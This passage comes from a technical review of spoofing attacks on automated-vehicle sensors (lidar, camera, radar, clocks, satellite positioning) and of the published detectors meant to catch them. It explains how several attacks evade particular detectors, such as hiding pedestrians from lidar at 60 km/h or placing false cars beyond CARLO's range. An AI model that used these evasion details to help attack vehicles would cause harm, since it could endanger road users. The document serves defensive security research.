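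The limit also depends on the assumption that attacks occur at random and at a steady rate. Attackers choose their targets, so an average over 430 million kilometres gives little idea of the risk on a street where someone has a grudge against robotaxis. The rate could also jump if somebody published instructions for a working attack that were cheap to follow.

Automated vehicles already face cruder interference than spoofing. Stumpf reports that Denver police believe one man has thrown eggs at Waymo vehicles about 30 times since the service began there in September 2026. Egg or dirt on a lens would count as probable spoofing under Liu and Qu's rule.

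## Experiments on detectors: what consistency checks have caught

Researchers have tested detectors against attacks they created themselves, because there is no confirmed attack on a vehicle in public service to study. Each of these detectors treats one source as correct, such as a map, a camera or an earlier lidar scan, and raises an alarm when another source differs from it by more than a threshold. None of the experiments ran Baidu's whole procedure, so each is evidence only for the part of that procedure it resembles.

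### Camera lanes against a public map

*A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks* (Sato, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LaneGuard, a detector that compares camera data with a map. It protects lane-centring systems, which steer a car along the lane its camera detects. A patch on the road that looks like dirt can make the software detect a lane that bends away, so the car steers out of its real lane.

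LaneGuard treats the map as correct and tests the camera. It uses free public maps, which usually show only the middle of the road, and a smartphone-grade satellite receiver, which can be several metres off. These can't establish where the lane lies, so LaneGuard compares shapes instead. It smooths the planned route into a curve, estimates the car's heading from its last two positions, and slides the route sideways until it passes through the car. It then computes the area between the route and the centre of the detected lane over the next 20 metres:

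δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane centre(x)| dx

LaneGuard raises an alarm when the area between the detected lane and the route exceeds 89.8 square metres with OpenStreetMap or 92.3 with Google Maps, an average gap of about 4.5 metres. This threshold is lenient, since a detected lane that veered off in a straight line at 20 degrees would be 7.3 metres from the route at the far end, but the area would be only 73 square metres, too small to raise an alarm.

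For the attack test, Sato and colleagues took 40 clips of real driving, half on highways and half on local roads, and simulated two attacks on each, one with a dirt patch that pulled the car left and one with a patch that pulled it right. LaneGuard detected 89% of these 80 attacks with either map. With OpenStreetMap, the average area was 141 square metres under attack and 29 without. The researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same 80 attacks, so the detection rate on new ones could be lower. When they replaced the map with the human driver's recorded path, the rate fell to 85%, which suggests that even a crude map is a better reference than another noisy measurement.

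The results also depended on how each map supplier draws roads. Without the smoothing step, the detection rate fell to 65% with Google Maps, whose route points are dense but jagged, and rose slightly to 91% with OpenStreetMap.

False alarms are the larger problem. On 11,558 clips of driving without an attack, LaneGuard wrongly flagged 12% of the images. At 20 images per second, that averages more than two false flags a second. The sample was fairly easy, because Sato and colleagues had left out slow driving and any clip in which the lane detector would have steered a metre or more from the human driver's path.

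Two cases illustrate the false alarms. In one, the software matched the car to the wrong point on the map, so the route curved while the real road stayed straight for about another 100 metres. In the other, the car was pointing slightly to the left of the road's direction. The camera had detected the lane correctly both times, and the error was in the map match or the estimated heading. A check that automatically treated the camera as faulty would have excluded a working sensor.

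LaneGuard did better in a live trial. Over 2 kilometres of highway at about 120 km/h, it raised no false alarms and missed a simulated attack in only four separate images, each lasting a twentieth of a second. But the drive took about a minute, and by the rule applied earlier to the LandShark robot, a minute without a false alarm is compatible with a true rate of up to 180 false alarms an hour.

LaneGuard gives some support to the idea of testing a camera against a map. However, it compares lane shape rather than the presence of signs or poles, and it does not use an HD map. A vehicle that knows its position to within 20 centimetres could set a much tighter threshold, though nobody has measured how much this would help LaneGuard.

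### Why combining images did not help

Sato and colleagues tried combining several images in LaneGuard by taking the mean, median, minimum or maximum area over windows of different lengths. None of these usefully improved the detection rate or the false alarm rate, although counting disagreements over time worked well on the LandShark. The minimum reduced false alarms slightly but missed many more attacks.

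Averaging removes only the part of an error that changes from one image to the next. If the errors in any two images have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n images leaves this fraction of the original spread:

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Averaging 20 images would cut the spread of the errors to 22% of its original size if the errors were independent, but only to 95% if their correlation were 0.9. Sato and colleagues don't report a correlation, but they attribute the result to the design, which smooths the route, assumes that the car points along the road, and so produces similar areas in neighbouring images. A wrong map match also carries over from one image to the next. At 120 km/h, a car takes three seconds to cover the 100 metres before the curve, so the same error appears in 60 images.

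This is experimental support for the earlier warning about treating repeated images of one hidden sign as separate observations.

### Predicting where image features should appear

PhyScout reverses LaneGuard's arrangement by treating the camera as correct and using it to check the vehicle's estimated position and the objects its software reports. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested it mainly in simulation.

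PhyScout picks out keypoints in each image, such as corners and edges that it can recognise again. It calculates their three-dimensional positions by comparing images taken from different places. It then uses the vehicle's estimated motion to predict where each keypoint should appear in the next image, matches the predictions with the keypoints it finds there, and averages the errors. A wrong position or distance makes the predictions inaccurate.

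The false car in the street shows why this can work. Suppose the camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A point on the false car, one metre above the ground and 20 metres ahead, should appear 25 pixels below the horizon. The camera image shows a patch of road there, 60 metres away. After the vehicle has driven 5 metres, a point on a real parked car would be 33 pixels below the horizon, but the patch of road is only 27 pixels below it. This 6-pixel difference is inconsistent with the lidar's distance. If the attacker keeps the false car 20 metres ahead of the moving vehicle, the predicted point stays at 25 pixels and the difference shrinks to about 2. Smooth asphalt may also offer too few keypoints to measure the difference.

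Xu and colleagues used a driving simulator with Baidu's Apollo software and altered the messages inside the software, instead of attacking simulated sensors. They tested five kinds of attack:

| Attack | False data | Condition for an alarm | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position jump | Vehicle suddenly placed elsewhere for ten images | Position shifts by more than 20 while the image error stays low | 75 ms |
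| Position drift | Sideways position shifted by a further 0.2 in each of ten images | Image error above 40 | 72 ms |
| False object | Obstacle added in front of the vehicle | Image error inside the object's box above 10 | 55 ms |
| Hidden object | Real obstacle moved far away | Box disappears while the image error stays below 10 | 58 ms |
| Wrong class | Car relabelled as a bird | Label changes while the image error stays below 10 | 57 ms |

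PhyScout detected all of the attacks. In the drift attack, the error reached 132, more than three times the threshold. But Xu and colleagues report only example runs, with no detection rate or false alarm rate for each attack. They also set the thresholds after observing normal and attacked runs in five scenarios per attack, choosing values that covered every attack.

The only rates reported for PhyScout come from a small indoor robot that drove towards a printed stop sign from 5 metres away at 1 metre per second. PhyScout detected every altered sign at three viewing angles and raised no false alarms for ordinary signs. The paper mentions 20 trials in one passage and 10 in another. Even 20 trials without a false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 14% per trial.

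The processing times support the claim that PhyScout responds within 100 milliseconds. Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn false data into a driving command, so an alarm could arrive before the vehicle acted. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would travel less than a metre before PhyScout responded. The 100-millisecond figure covers only processing, and a vehicle that waited for several disagreements to avoid false alarms would need longer.

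Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the camera creates a single point of failure, and they exclude very dim light and heavy fog. Their 2025 follow-up, *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* by Xu, Deng and Zhang, shows how this reliance limits detection. Outside fog, the detector caught 99.5% of attacks of four kinds. That figure probably rests on additional runs or a count of images, because ten simulations for each attack in each kind of weather would make only 80 runs without fog, and one miss in 80 would lower the rate to 98.8%.

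The new detector's detection rate fell to zero in fog. Two other detectors in the comparison also failed completely in fog, although in better weather one had caught 74% of hidden-object attacks and the other 99% of class changes. On highways, the new detector raised false alarms because it could follow fewer keypoints at high speed, but the paper gives no rate for these false alarms.

PhyScout's main contribution to static-object checks is using an apparently empty camera view as evidence against a lidar detection. It doesn't identify fixed objects or compare them with an HD map, and it fails in the weather where radar would be most useful.

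### Gaps and shadows in lidar data

A lidar scan can also contain evidence that an object in it is false. A solid car stops the laser pulses that hit it, so the scan should contain almost nothing from inside the car or directly behind it. Attackers in early experiments could add only about 200 points to a scan. A real car 5 to 10 metres away returns about 2,000 points, so a false one at that distance is full of gaps.

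Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, used these gaps in a detector called CARLO. It treats the physics of occlusion as its reference and calculates two ratios for each box in which the software has detected a vehicle:

g = points behind the box / all points in the same wedge of view

f = cells in the box that laser pulses crossed freely / all cells in the box

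Both ratios should be low for a real car and high for a false one. The first takes about 5 milliseconds to calculate, but returns from the ground make real and false cars harder to tell apart. The second separates them more clearly but takes about 100 milliseconds. CARLO uses the quick ratio for the obvious cases and calculates the slow one only for the rest, which takes an average of 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle overall.

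Sun and colleagues added false cars 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle in KITTI, a public set of driving recordings from Karlsruhe. The strongest attacks fooled three object detectors more than 95% of the time without CARLO and less than 9.5% of the time with it. With CARLO, the average success rate across attacks of different strengths was about 5.5%.

At least 99.5% of CARLO's alarms were correct, and the false ones were all triggered by real vehicles at least 40 metres away. But that percentage comes from recordings full of attacks. If each scan contained one fake car and CARLO caught 95% of them, a 0.5% share of false alarms would mean about one false alarm every 210 scans. At ten scans a second, that is one every 21 seconds, and on a road with no attackers every alarm would be false.

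CARLO works less well for pedestrians and cyclists, whose real point counts are closer to what an attacker can produce. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) therefore examines an object's shadow, the area behind it that the laser can't reach. The researchers first checked 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found such shadows for 597 of 607 objects.

If the lidar is mounted at height H, and an object of height h is at distance d, the shadow on the ground has length

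l = d · h / (H − h)

For a car 1.5 metres high, 8 metres from a lidar mounted at 2 metres, this gives 24 metres. Shadow-Catcher searches the first 20 centimetres above the ground in this area for points that should not be there. Points near the object or the shadow's centre line receive a high weight, because stray returns are more likely near the edges. With both weights running from 1 down to a minimum w, the anomaly score is

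score = (average of the products of the two weights − w²) / (1 − w²)

The score runs from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counts as suspicious. Because the score is an average, one badly placed stray point can push it above the threshold. A second classifier therefore checks whether the points form dense clusters, as points from the ground behind a false object usually do.

Hau and colleagues inserted cars, pedestrians and cyclists into 600 scenes, again 5 to 8 metres ahead. The score alone detected 94% of the false objects and wrongly flagged 6.9% of the real ones. If these errors were independent and each scene had about five objects, as in their KITTI sample, roughly 30% of scenes would contain at least one false flag. The cluster classifier, which was about 96% accurate, could correct some of these errors.

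Neither detector would help much with the false car in the street, which is 20 metres away. At 20 to 25 metres, a real car in KITTI returned only 208 points on average, so an attacker who can add 200 points could match it. Hau and colleagues put the effective range of Shadow-Catcher at 10 metres, because further out the attacker could also imitate the shadow. A lidar with finer resolution would extend that range, unless attackers learned to add more points.

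### Objects without a history

A false car that suddenly appears is also absent from earlier lidar scans. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a detector, 3D-TC2, that uses this absence. It treats the previous 20 scans as correct, and a neural network predicts from them what should occupy each cell of a grid around the vehicle. 3D-TC2 flags a newly detected car as false if most cells inside its box are not predicted to contain a vehicle.

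To test 3D-TC2, researchers inserted a false object into single scans at 362 moments from 10 recorded drives. For each of two standard object detectors, they took the false objects that fooled it and measured how many of these 3D-TC2 caught.

| False object | Caught with PointPillars | Caught with SECOND |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

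The 95% for cyclists is less impressive than it seems because, even without an attack, the network labelled only 1% to 10% of the cells in cyclists' boxes as cyclists. Many real cyclists would probably fail the majority test too.

The result for cars is strong, but only for attacks that last a single scan. The recordings contain about 20 scans a second, so a false car that persisted for one second would have supplied the whole history that the network uses. You et al. left such attacks for later work. A real pedestrian who steps out from behind a van also has no history, so treating every sudden object as false would be dangerous.

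3D-TC2 tests part of what Baidu's flowchart needs for unmapped and dynamic objects. Unlike the flowchart, it can cast doubt on the sensor that reports an object. A parked car would easily pass the check, since the lidar usually detects it well before the automated vehicle gets close.

### Attackers who know the detector

Sun and colleagues tested their detector, CARLO, against an attacker who knows how it works. They tried to make the false car's box smaller, which would reduce the share of free space inside it. This failed because the attack could only move or rotate all the false points together, which barely changed the box's size. An attacker who could place each point separately might do better.

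Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues defeated CARLO more simply in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), by placing the false car further away. Outside the zone just ahead of the vehicle, attacks succeeded about as often as with no defence. An attacker could start with a distant false car and bring it closer, so that the vehicle would have tracked it for many scans before CARLO could detect it. They also found that simple spoofing succeeded less than 5% of the time against several detectors that combined camera and lidar, even without any special defence.

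A different attack removed real objects from the lidar data. CARLO examines only the boxes that the object detector produces, so it cannot detect that a car or pedestrian has disappeared. *You Can't See Me* (2022) reports a 100% success rate in such cases. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau and Demetriou, 2022) addresses part of this problem by working backwards from shadows, finding empty areas in the scan and inferring which objects caused them. This method can recover an object that the detection software missed, as long as the object's shadow remains in the data.

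Shadow-Catcher makes a new attack possible, because attackers could add lidar points to a real pedestrian's shadow so that the vehicle dismisses the pedestrian as false. Hau and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the classifier's exact decision rule, and calculated that fooling it would usually take at least 200 extra points. That was the most any attacker had demonstrated at the time, so the defence had almost no margin. Hau and colleagues write that no such defence would work if attackers can match the lidar's own point density.

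Both tests on PhyScout examined whether an attacker could cause false alarms. In one, the attacker had to move more than 62% of the keypoints in an image to disturb the result. In the other, the researchers optimised small patches to raise the error, but it stayed below 5, and the lowest threshold was 10. One published average is higher than the maximum given for the same patch size, so at least one of these figures is wrong. Neither test examined whether an attacker could keep the error low while the lidar reported a false car, which would be necessary to get the false car past PhyScout.

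Sato and colleagues did not test LaneGuard against an informed attacker. They suggest that such an attacker could steer the car off course slowly enough to stay under the detection threshold. They also suggest that the driver would then have time to intervene, but this does not apply to driverless taxis.

### From shadows to the map

The map test suggested earlier also relies on occlusion. If the camera can still read a mapped sign behind a reported car, the detection is probably false. None of these experiments tried this test, so the details that follow are inferences.

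Suppose the false car is 1.8 metres wide and stands in the middle of the lane, 20 metres ahead. A real car there would hide a strip that widens with distance, to 3.6 metres at 40 metres and 7.2 metres at 80. It would hide lane lines 1.75 metres to either side from about 39 metres onwards, and the bases of poles 3 metres to the side from about 67 metres. If the map lists a pole every 20 metres and the camera can recognise poles up to 120 metres away, two or three of their bases should be hidden at any time.

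A camera 1.5 metres above the road could read a tall speed-limit sign over the roof of a real car, so seeing the sign might be only weak evidence that a reported car is fake. Lane lines and the lower parts of poles are better evidence because a real car would cover them. The check would therefore need a map with heights, or at least a rule that ignores everything above the reported object.

Suppose the camera detects 90% of the visible poles and wrongly reports 2% of the hidden ones. Each pole it detects behind the car then multiplies the odds that the car is false by 45, while each pole it fails to detect divides those odds by only about ten. Several poles would provide much stronger evidence than one, but they would not be fully independent, because a single error in the vehicle's estimated position could make all of them appear in the wrong place.

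This check also works at distances where CARLO and Shadow-Catcher fail. Their limits depend on the number of laser points, which the attacker controls. Adding points to a lidar scan does not change the camera's view of a pole, so an attacker would also have to hide the right poles from the camera.

The same reasoning could reveal a hidden object. If an attack removed the parked car from the lidar's object list, and the camera and lidar both missed several neighbouring mapped poles behind it, the most likely explanation would be that something solid was blocking the view. Roadworks could also have removed the poles, so the vehicle should treat the place as possibly occupied but not take the missing poles as proof of an attack.

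### Comparing lidar scans between vehicles

A laser aimed at one vehicle's lidar does not affect the lidar on another, so a second vehicle can provide a reference. In *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023), nearby vehicles exchange lidar scans. Each vehicle first removes the points that belong to fixed structures on its map, such as walls. It then marks the area that each remaining object occupies or hides from view.

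Suppose vehicle A detects an object, and P is the set of its points projected onto the ground. U is the area that vehicle B marks as occupied or hidden. The rule for a false object is:

if any part of P lies outside U, A's object is false

Vehicle B can contradict vehicle A only about places that B can see. If a van blocks B's view of the object, B marks the place as possibly occupied and does not contradict A. Baidu's flowchart lacks this "clear view" condition. The vehicles then avoid the area that both mark as occupied or hidden. Zhang and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold, this area always contains the real obstacles in the vehicles' shared view.

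The method makes the demanding assumptions that at most one attack takes place, that a spoofer can affect only one lidar, and that the vehicles know their positions. It does not cover a neighbour that sends false data. It allows a margin for measurement noise, but if B's map position were wrong by more than that margin, the two scans could disagree about a real pedestrian, and A might discard the detection.

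Zhang and colleagues simulated two vehicles 20 metres apart in four scenarios: a visible pedestrian with no attack, a false object 8 metres ahead of one vehicle, and two attacks that hid the pedestrian. The method classified all four correctly. Four scenarios can show that the logic works, but they are too few to give a useful estimate of the detection rate or false alarm rate.

The method makes little use of the map. Like the method in Baidu's later patent, it removes mapped structures before looking for obstacles, so it can't test whether the lidar detects a speed-limit sign. It does provide an independent check on unmapped objects, for which a single vehicle's map is little help. Two vehicles of the same model may still make the same mistakes, as Waymo's did at the closed freeway lanes.

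### Checking the position and the other sensors

Every comparison with a map depends on the vehicle's estimated position. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) describe a laser attack that shifts the position a vehicle calculates from its lidar, even in city streets with plenty of landmarks. Their defence, ISD-SLAM, compares that position with one from inertial dead reckoning, which adds up the vehicle's measured movements from a known starting point. They report that it detected the attacks accurately and reduced the position error they caused.

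A laser can't spoof the inertial unit directly, because the unit receives no light from outside. But the unit's own small errors add up over time, so a slow enough shift in the lidar position could look like ordinary drift. A static-object check would compare the lidar and inertial positions before testing against the map. If the lidar position looked doubtful, the vehicle would then not exclude its camera for failing to find a sign where that position predicted one.

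Direct comparisons between sensors have a different weakness. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), which uses mirrors to deceive lidar, notes that earlier defences flag a lidar object with no match in the camera image. These defences assume that such mismatches are rare and usually mean spoofing. But a mirror can produce one by reflecting the lidar's own light, and ordinary sensor errors also produce them. An attacker can also avoid a mismatch by making the camera and lidar agree, as Khan (2026) did in simulation in *Cross-Modal Phantom*.

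Radar could help in both cases, since it would normally detect a real car but not a fake one created with a mirror or a laser. But none of the detectors tested in these experiments compares camera, lidar and radar detections of the same object or checks a sensor against individual signs or poles on an HD map.

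## Experiments that corrupt one input: a sensor, the clock, the position or the map

An attack that corrupts one input leaves the others correct, so a cross-check can compare the corrupted input with them. A false object in the lidar data conflicts with the camera at one spot, while a false position makes every sign on the map appear to have moved. The evidence is uneven because researchers have carried out some of these attacks on moving vehicles and others only on stationary equipment or in simulation.

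### Hiding a pedestrian from a lidar at 60 km/h

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, list earlier physical lidar spoofing attacks on moving targets, none of which involved a speed above 5 km/h or a distance above 15 metres. They attacked a car driving at up to 60 km/h on a private road, from up to 110 metres away.

The team tried to hide a pedestrian who stood beside the lane, 10 metres from the laser. They drove four times at each of six speeds and measured how often detection software missed the pedestrian in the lidar data. They used two recent lidars, one of which had pulse fingerprinting, which lets a lidar recognise its own pulses by their timing. The table counts each miss under attack as a success and compares the results at 60 km/h with the misses when there was no attack.

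| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar: missed under attack | First lidar: missed without attack | Fingerprinting lidar: missed under attack | Fingerprinting lidar: missed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
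| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

With the first lidar, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until the car was 20 metres away, which is its braking distance at this speed, not counting reaction time. With the fingerprinting lidar, the attack always succeeded beyond 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, the software missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack, so it made little difference at that range.

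The camera and radar should still detect the pedestrian, so the attack leaves a large disagreement. The car takes three seconds to go from 70 metres away to 20. In the earlier example of the transient fault model, the camera and lidar became strongly inconsistent after four disagreements in ten rounds. Four disagreements would take 0.4 seconds here, during which the car would travel about 7 metres.

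The map could also help, because the attack removes far more than the pedestrian. In stationary tests on the fingerprinting lidars, it removed at least 96% of the points across a 20-degree sector, which at 40 metres covers 14 metres of road and roadside. Any mapped sign or pole in that sector would vanish from the lidar data but remain visible to the camera. Baidu's flowchart includes a test for this failure, but it works only if there is a mapped object in the sector.

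A lorry can also hide several signs at once, but it returns a dense surface of points, whereas this attack leaves scattered ones. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think software could detect the random pattern fairly easily. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), however, describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones. Both can be right if software can detect the attack from the overall pattern but cannot identify individual false points. The vehicle could then mark the lidar as unreliable in that direction, but it would need another sensor to find out what was there.

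The team also attacked a small automated vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving program. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car. When the attack hid the inflatable car from the lidar, the vehicle hit it at about 5 km/h. In a second test, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a false wall and stayed stopped until the attack ended. The vehicle detected obstacles by lidar, so the tests show the danger of having no other sensor to override it. They do not show whether a cross-check would have prevented the crash.

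### False objects are harder to create on newer lidars

The false wall worked on a lidar with a predictable scanning pattern. In a separate test at 60 km/h, the attack added about 1,000 points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 metres ahead. This is well above the limit of about 200 points assumed in the designs of CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, so a check on this type of lidar can no longer rely on that limit.

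*LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023) compared spoofing across nine lidars and three main types of object detector. It found that much of the earlier research had considered only one older model, and that an attacker could not control false points on the eight newer models as precisely as earlier researchers had assumed. One reason is that many recent lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, so an attacker cannot predict when a false pulse should arrive. Manufacturers added this feature to stop lidars from interfering with one another, but it also protects against spoofing.

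Hiding an object takes less precision than faking one. The same team found a removal attack that works despite random timing, and it made five cars undetectable. Pulse fingerprinting cut that attack's success rate to about 2%, but the stronger attack of 2025 largely overcame this defence too. In an outdoor test with a stationary lidar, the 2025 attack hid a real car 12 metres away with a 98% success rate over 15 seconds.

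For a vehicle with a new lidar, a hidden object is therefore a more realistic threat than the false car in the street. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey of 121 papers by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, agrees that false objects less than 5 metres away are still hard to create on modern lidars. But it points out that a moving false object further away can cause hard braking, because the prediction software may expect the object to cross the vehicle's path. A cross-check would have to reject such an object at medium range, before the prediction software acted on it.

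Attackers can also deceive a lidar without lasers. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes attacks with radio-frequency signals, which hid a car from the lidar of a vehicle moving at less than 10 km/h. Such signals may also shut the lidar down, which would be easy to detect because every mapped object would disappear from the lidar data at once. Mirrors can add or hide objects, according to *Seeing is Deceiving*. Pulse fingerprinting offers no obvious protection against mirrors, because they reflect the lidar's own light.

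### Cameras: false signs and false distances

Some attacks use light to make a camera detect an object that isn't there. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) showed that two commercial driver-assistance systems treated images that appeared for a split second as real objects. A projected pedestrian has no solid body, so a working lidar and radar would detect nothing standing there. As with the false car in the street, one sensor detects an object that the others don't, but here the attacked sensor is the camera.

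Other attacks change only what a real object appears to be. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) used infrared laser light, which people cannot see but some cameras record, to make software misread traffic signs. The attack succeeded up to 100% of the time in stationary indoor tests and at least 80.5% of the time outdoors with a moving vehicle. Only the map could contradict the camera's reading, as with altered digits on a speed-limit sign.

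A third possibility is to leave the object and its label alone and change its distance. A stereo camera estimates distance from two images taken side by side:

distance = f · b / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels, b is the spacing between the lenses, and d is the disparity, the number of pixels by which an object's position differs between the two images. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, an object 20 metres away has a disparity of 6 pixels. If the software matches the wrong points, it places the object at 40 metres when it gets a disparity of 3 pixels and at 8 metres when it gets 15 pixels.

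In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used simple repeating patterns to make cameras misjudge distance. On one commercial camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of false distances was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular driving program. They tested speeds of up to 40 km/h only in simulation.

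A cross-check has to compare distances to catch this attack, because every sensor detects the obstacle. If the camera places a parked car 12 metres closer than the lidar does, almost any sensible matching limit would reveal the conflict. The check has little time, though. At ten rounds a second, half a second allows only five rounds. The camera and lidar in the earlier example had to disagree four times to raise an alarm, and the vehicle might already be braking by then.

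The researchers also tested a model that fuses stereo images with lidar data before estimating distance. This model outputs only one distance for each point, so a cross-check would need the lidar's own measurement from before the fusion. The researchers found existing defences ineffective and proposed one that uses similarity scores from the image matching to find and suppress doubtful distances.

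### Radar: false targets that resemble ordinary ghosts

*mmSpoof* (Vennam, Jain and colleagues, 2023) made commercial automotive radars report false distances and speeds in realistic driving tests. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2024) used a physical prototype to add, remove and move objects in a radar's output without knowing the radar's settings beforehand.

A false radar object has no counterpart in the camera or lidar data, but neither does an ordinary radar ghost near a guardrail, so a single mismatch is weak evidence of an attack. The radar's own speed measurement can also expose a false object. A fixed object 20 metres straight ahead must approach at the vehicle's speed, so this check would catch an attacker who gets the distance right but the speed wrong, though not one who can control both.

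If the radar already discards stationary returns, an attack that hides the speed-limit sign does not change its output, so the check would again need the unfiltered detections. In fog, the camera and lidar may detect too little to show that a radar object is false.

### Old data with a new time

A sensor can mislead even when all its measurements are correct, if its data arrive late with a false timestamp. Suppose the vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second and its lidar data are a tenth of a second old. The vehicle has moved 1 metre since the scan, so the lidar data place the speed-limit sign 41 metres ahead, while the camera's current image shows it at 40 metres.

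For a fixed object straight ahead, the error is

distance error = vehicle speed × delay

For a static object, the position error caused by a clock delay disappears when the vehicle stops and doubles when its speed doubles. For an oncoming car, the error depends on the combined speed of both vehicles, so at 20 metres per second a delay of a tenth of a second produces an error of 2 metres. If the vehicle is turning at 20 degrees per second, the same delay also shifts an object 40 metres away sideways by 1.4 metres.

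In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2025) call this attack DejaVu. They delayed camera or lidar data in public driving recordings and ran two detectors that combine both sensors. The scores below are average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Detector and object | No delay | Camera one frame late | Lidar one frame late | Both one frame late |
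|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, cars | 84.1 | 84.1 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| MVXNet, pedestrians | 87.6 | 87.6 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| BEVFusion, cars | 88.8 | 82.2 | 30.5 | 9.6 |
| BEVFusion, traffic cones | 78.6 | 67.8 | 60.7 | 36.0 |
| BEVFusion, barriers | 70.9 | 65.5 | 62.7 | 44.7 |

The fall from 84.1 to 9.7 is the 88.5% drop that the researchers highlight. Some of it probably comes from cars that the detector found slightly out of place, so it does not mean that 88.5% of cars vanished. The usual rule for cars in the KITTI recordings counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. A box 4 metres long that is 1 metre too far away overlaps by only 60%, so it counts as both a missed car and a false detection.

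Results for fixed objects worsened less than those for cars, as expected, since only the vehicle's own motion displaces fixed objects. It is harder to explain why, for BEVFusion, a lidar delay of five frames did no more harm than a delay of one, although older data should be further out of place.

The researchers also tested a program that tracks cars over time, and it depended more on the camera. A camera delay of three frames reduced its tracking accuracy by 73%. Delaying both sensors by five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames in each sensor reduced it by 60.5%. The mismatch between the sensors caused most of the loss in this test, which is encouraging for a cross-check that looks for such mismatches. Equal delays are harder for it to detect, because the camera and lidar data still match even though the scene has already changed.

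In the DejaVu experiments on a small automotive network, false times caused the software to pair camera images with the wrong lidar scans. In a simulator running Autoware, old lidar data led to a head-on collision with a truck in one case and emergency braking for a car that had already passed in another. DejaVu was not tested on a real vehicle. An attacker would need access to the vehicle's internal network, which is a much greater obstacle than having to stand at the roadside with a laser.

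Shahriar and colleagues suggest that sensors sign their timestamps and number their messages so that the vehicle can reject old data. They also argue that PhyScout would overlook small delays, but they did not test this. Fixed objects could reveal such a delay if the check uses enough of them. For a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second, a delay of 0.05 seconds makes each object appear to shift by 0.5 metres. If the radar's distance error is 0.2 metres and the lidar's is 0.05, the average gap between them over ten objects should be accurate to about 0.07 metres. A steady gap of 0.5 metres would then stand out, even if each object had passed its own matching test.

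If the vehicle also used the late lidar data to find its position, the estimate would be 1 metre behind the vehicle and the old scan would match the map perfectly. The current camera and radar data would then seem to place every sign 1 metre too close, so a check against the map would wrongly flag the camera and radar instead of the lidar.

### Why a wrong position moves every mapped object

Suppose the vehicle is at (100, 200) on the map, heading north, but its software places it 2 metres too far east, at (102, 200). From that wrong position, the sign at (103, 240) should appear 1 metre to the right. The camera, lidar and radar all detect it 3 metres to the right. They also detect all the other mapped objects 2 metres further right than expected, because each expected location is calculated from the same wrong vehicle position.

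More generally, let the estimated position be a metres ahead of the true one and b metres to its left, and let the estimated heading be too far anticlockwise by a small angle ε, in radians. For an object that is really F metres forward and L metres left, the gaps between its detected and expected positions are

forward gap = a − ε · L

sideways gap = b + ε · F

Five mapped objects give ten gaps, so software can solve for the three unknowns, a, b and ε, and then test whether this one error explains all ten. If it does, the position is probably wrong. If one sign remains 2 metres out of place while the others fit, someone may have moved the sign or spoofed its detection.

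Baidu's flowchart has no such step and, read literally, would exclude every sensor. A repaired version could look for a common shift first.

The method can miss a position error on streets where similar objects are evenly spaced. If identical poles stand every 20 metres and the position is wrong by 20 metres along the road, every detected pole lines up with the wrong pole on the map, and the gaps are all close to zero. A junction or a sign with a unique shape or text would reveal the error.

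### Attacks on satellite and lidar positioning

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) presents FusionRipper, an attack that uses false satellite signals against localisation software that combines satellite, lidar and inertial data, including the software in Baidu's Apollo. The lidar usually limits the effect of a false satellite position, but sometimes the software gives the lidar estimate little weight, and the false position can then dominate the combined estimate.

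On recorded drives, attacks of up to two minutes shifted the position far enough to take the vehicle off the road in at least 97% of attempts, and far enough to put it in the oncoming lane in at least 91%. The tests used recorded data and simulation, so nobody has shown these rates on a moving vehicle.

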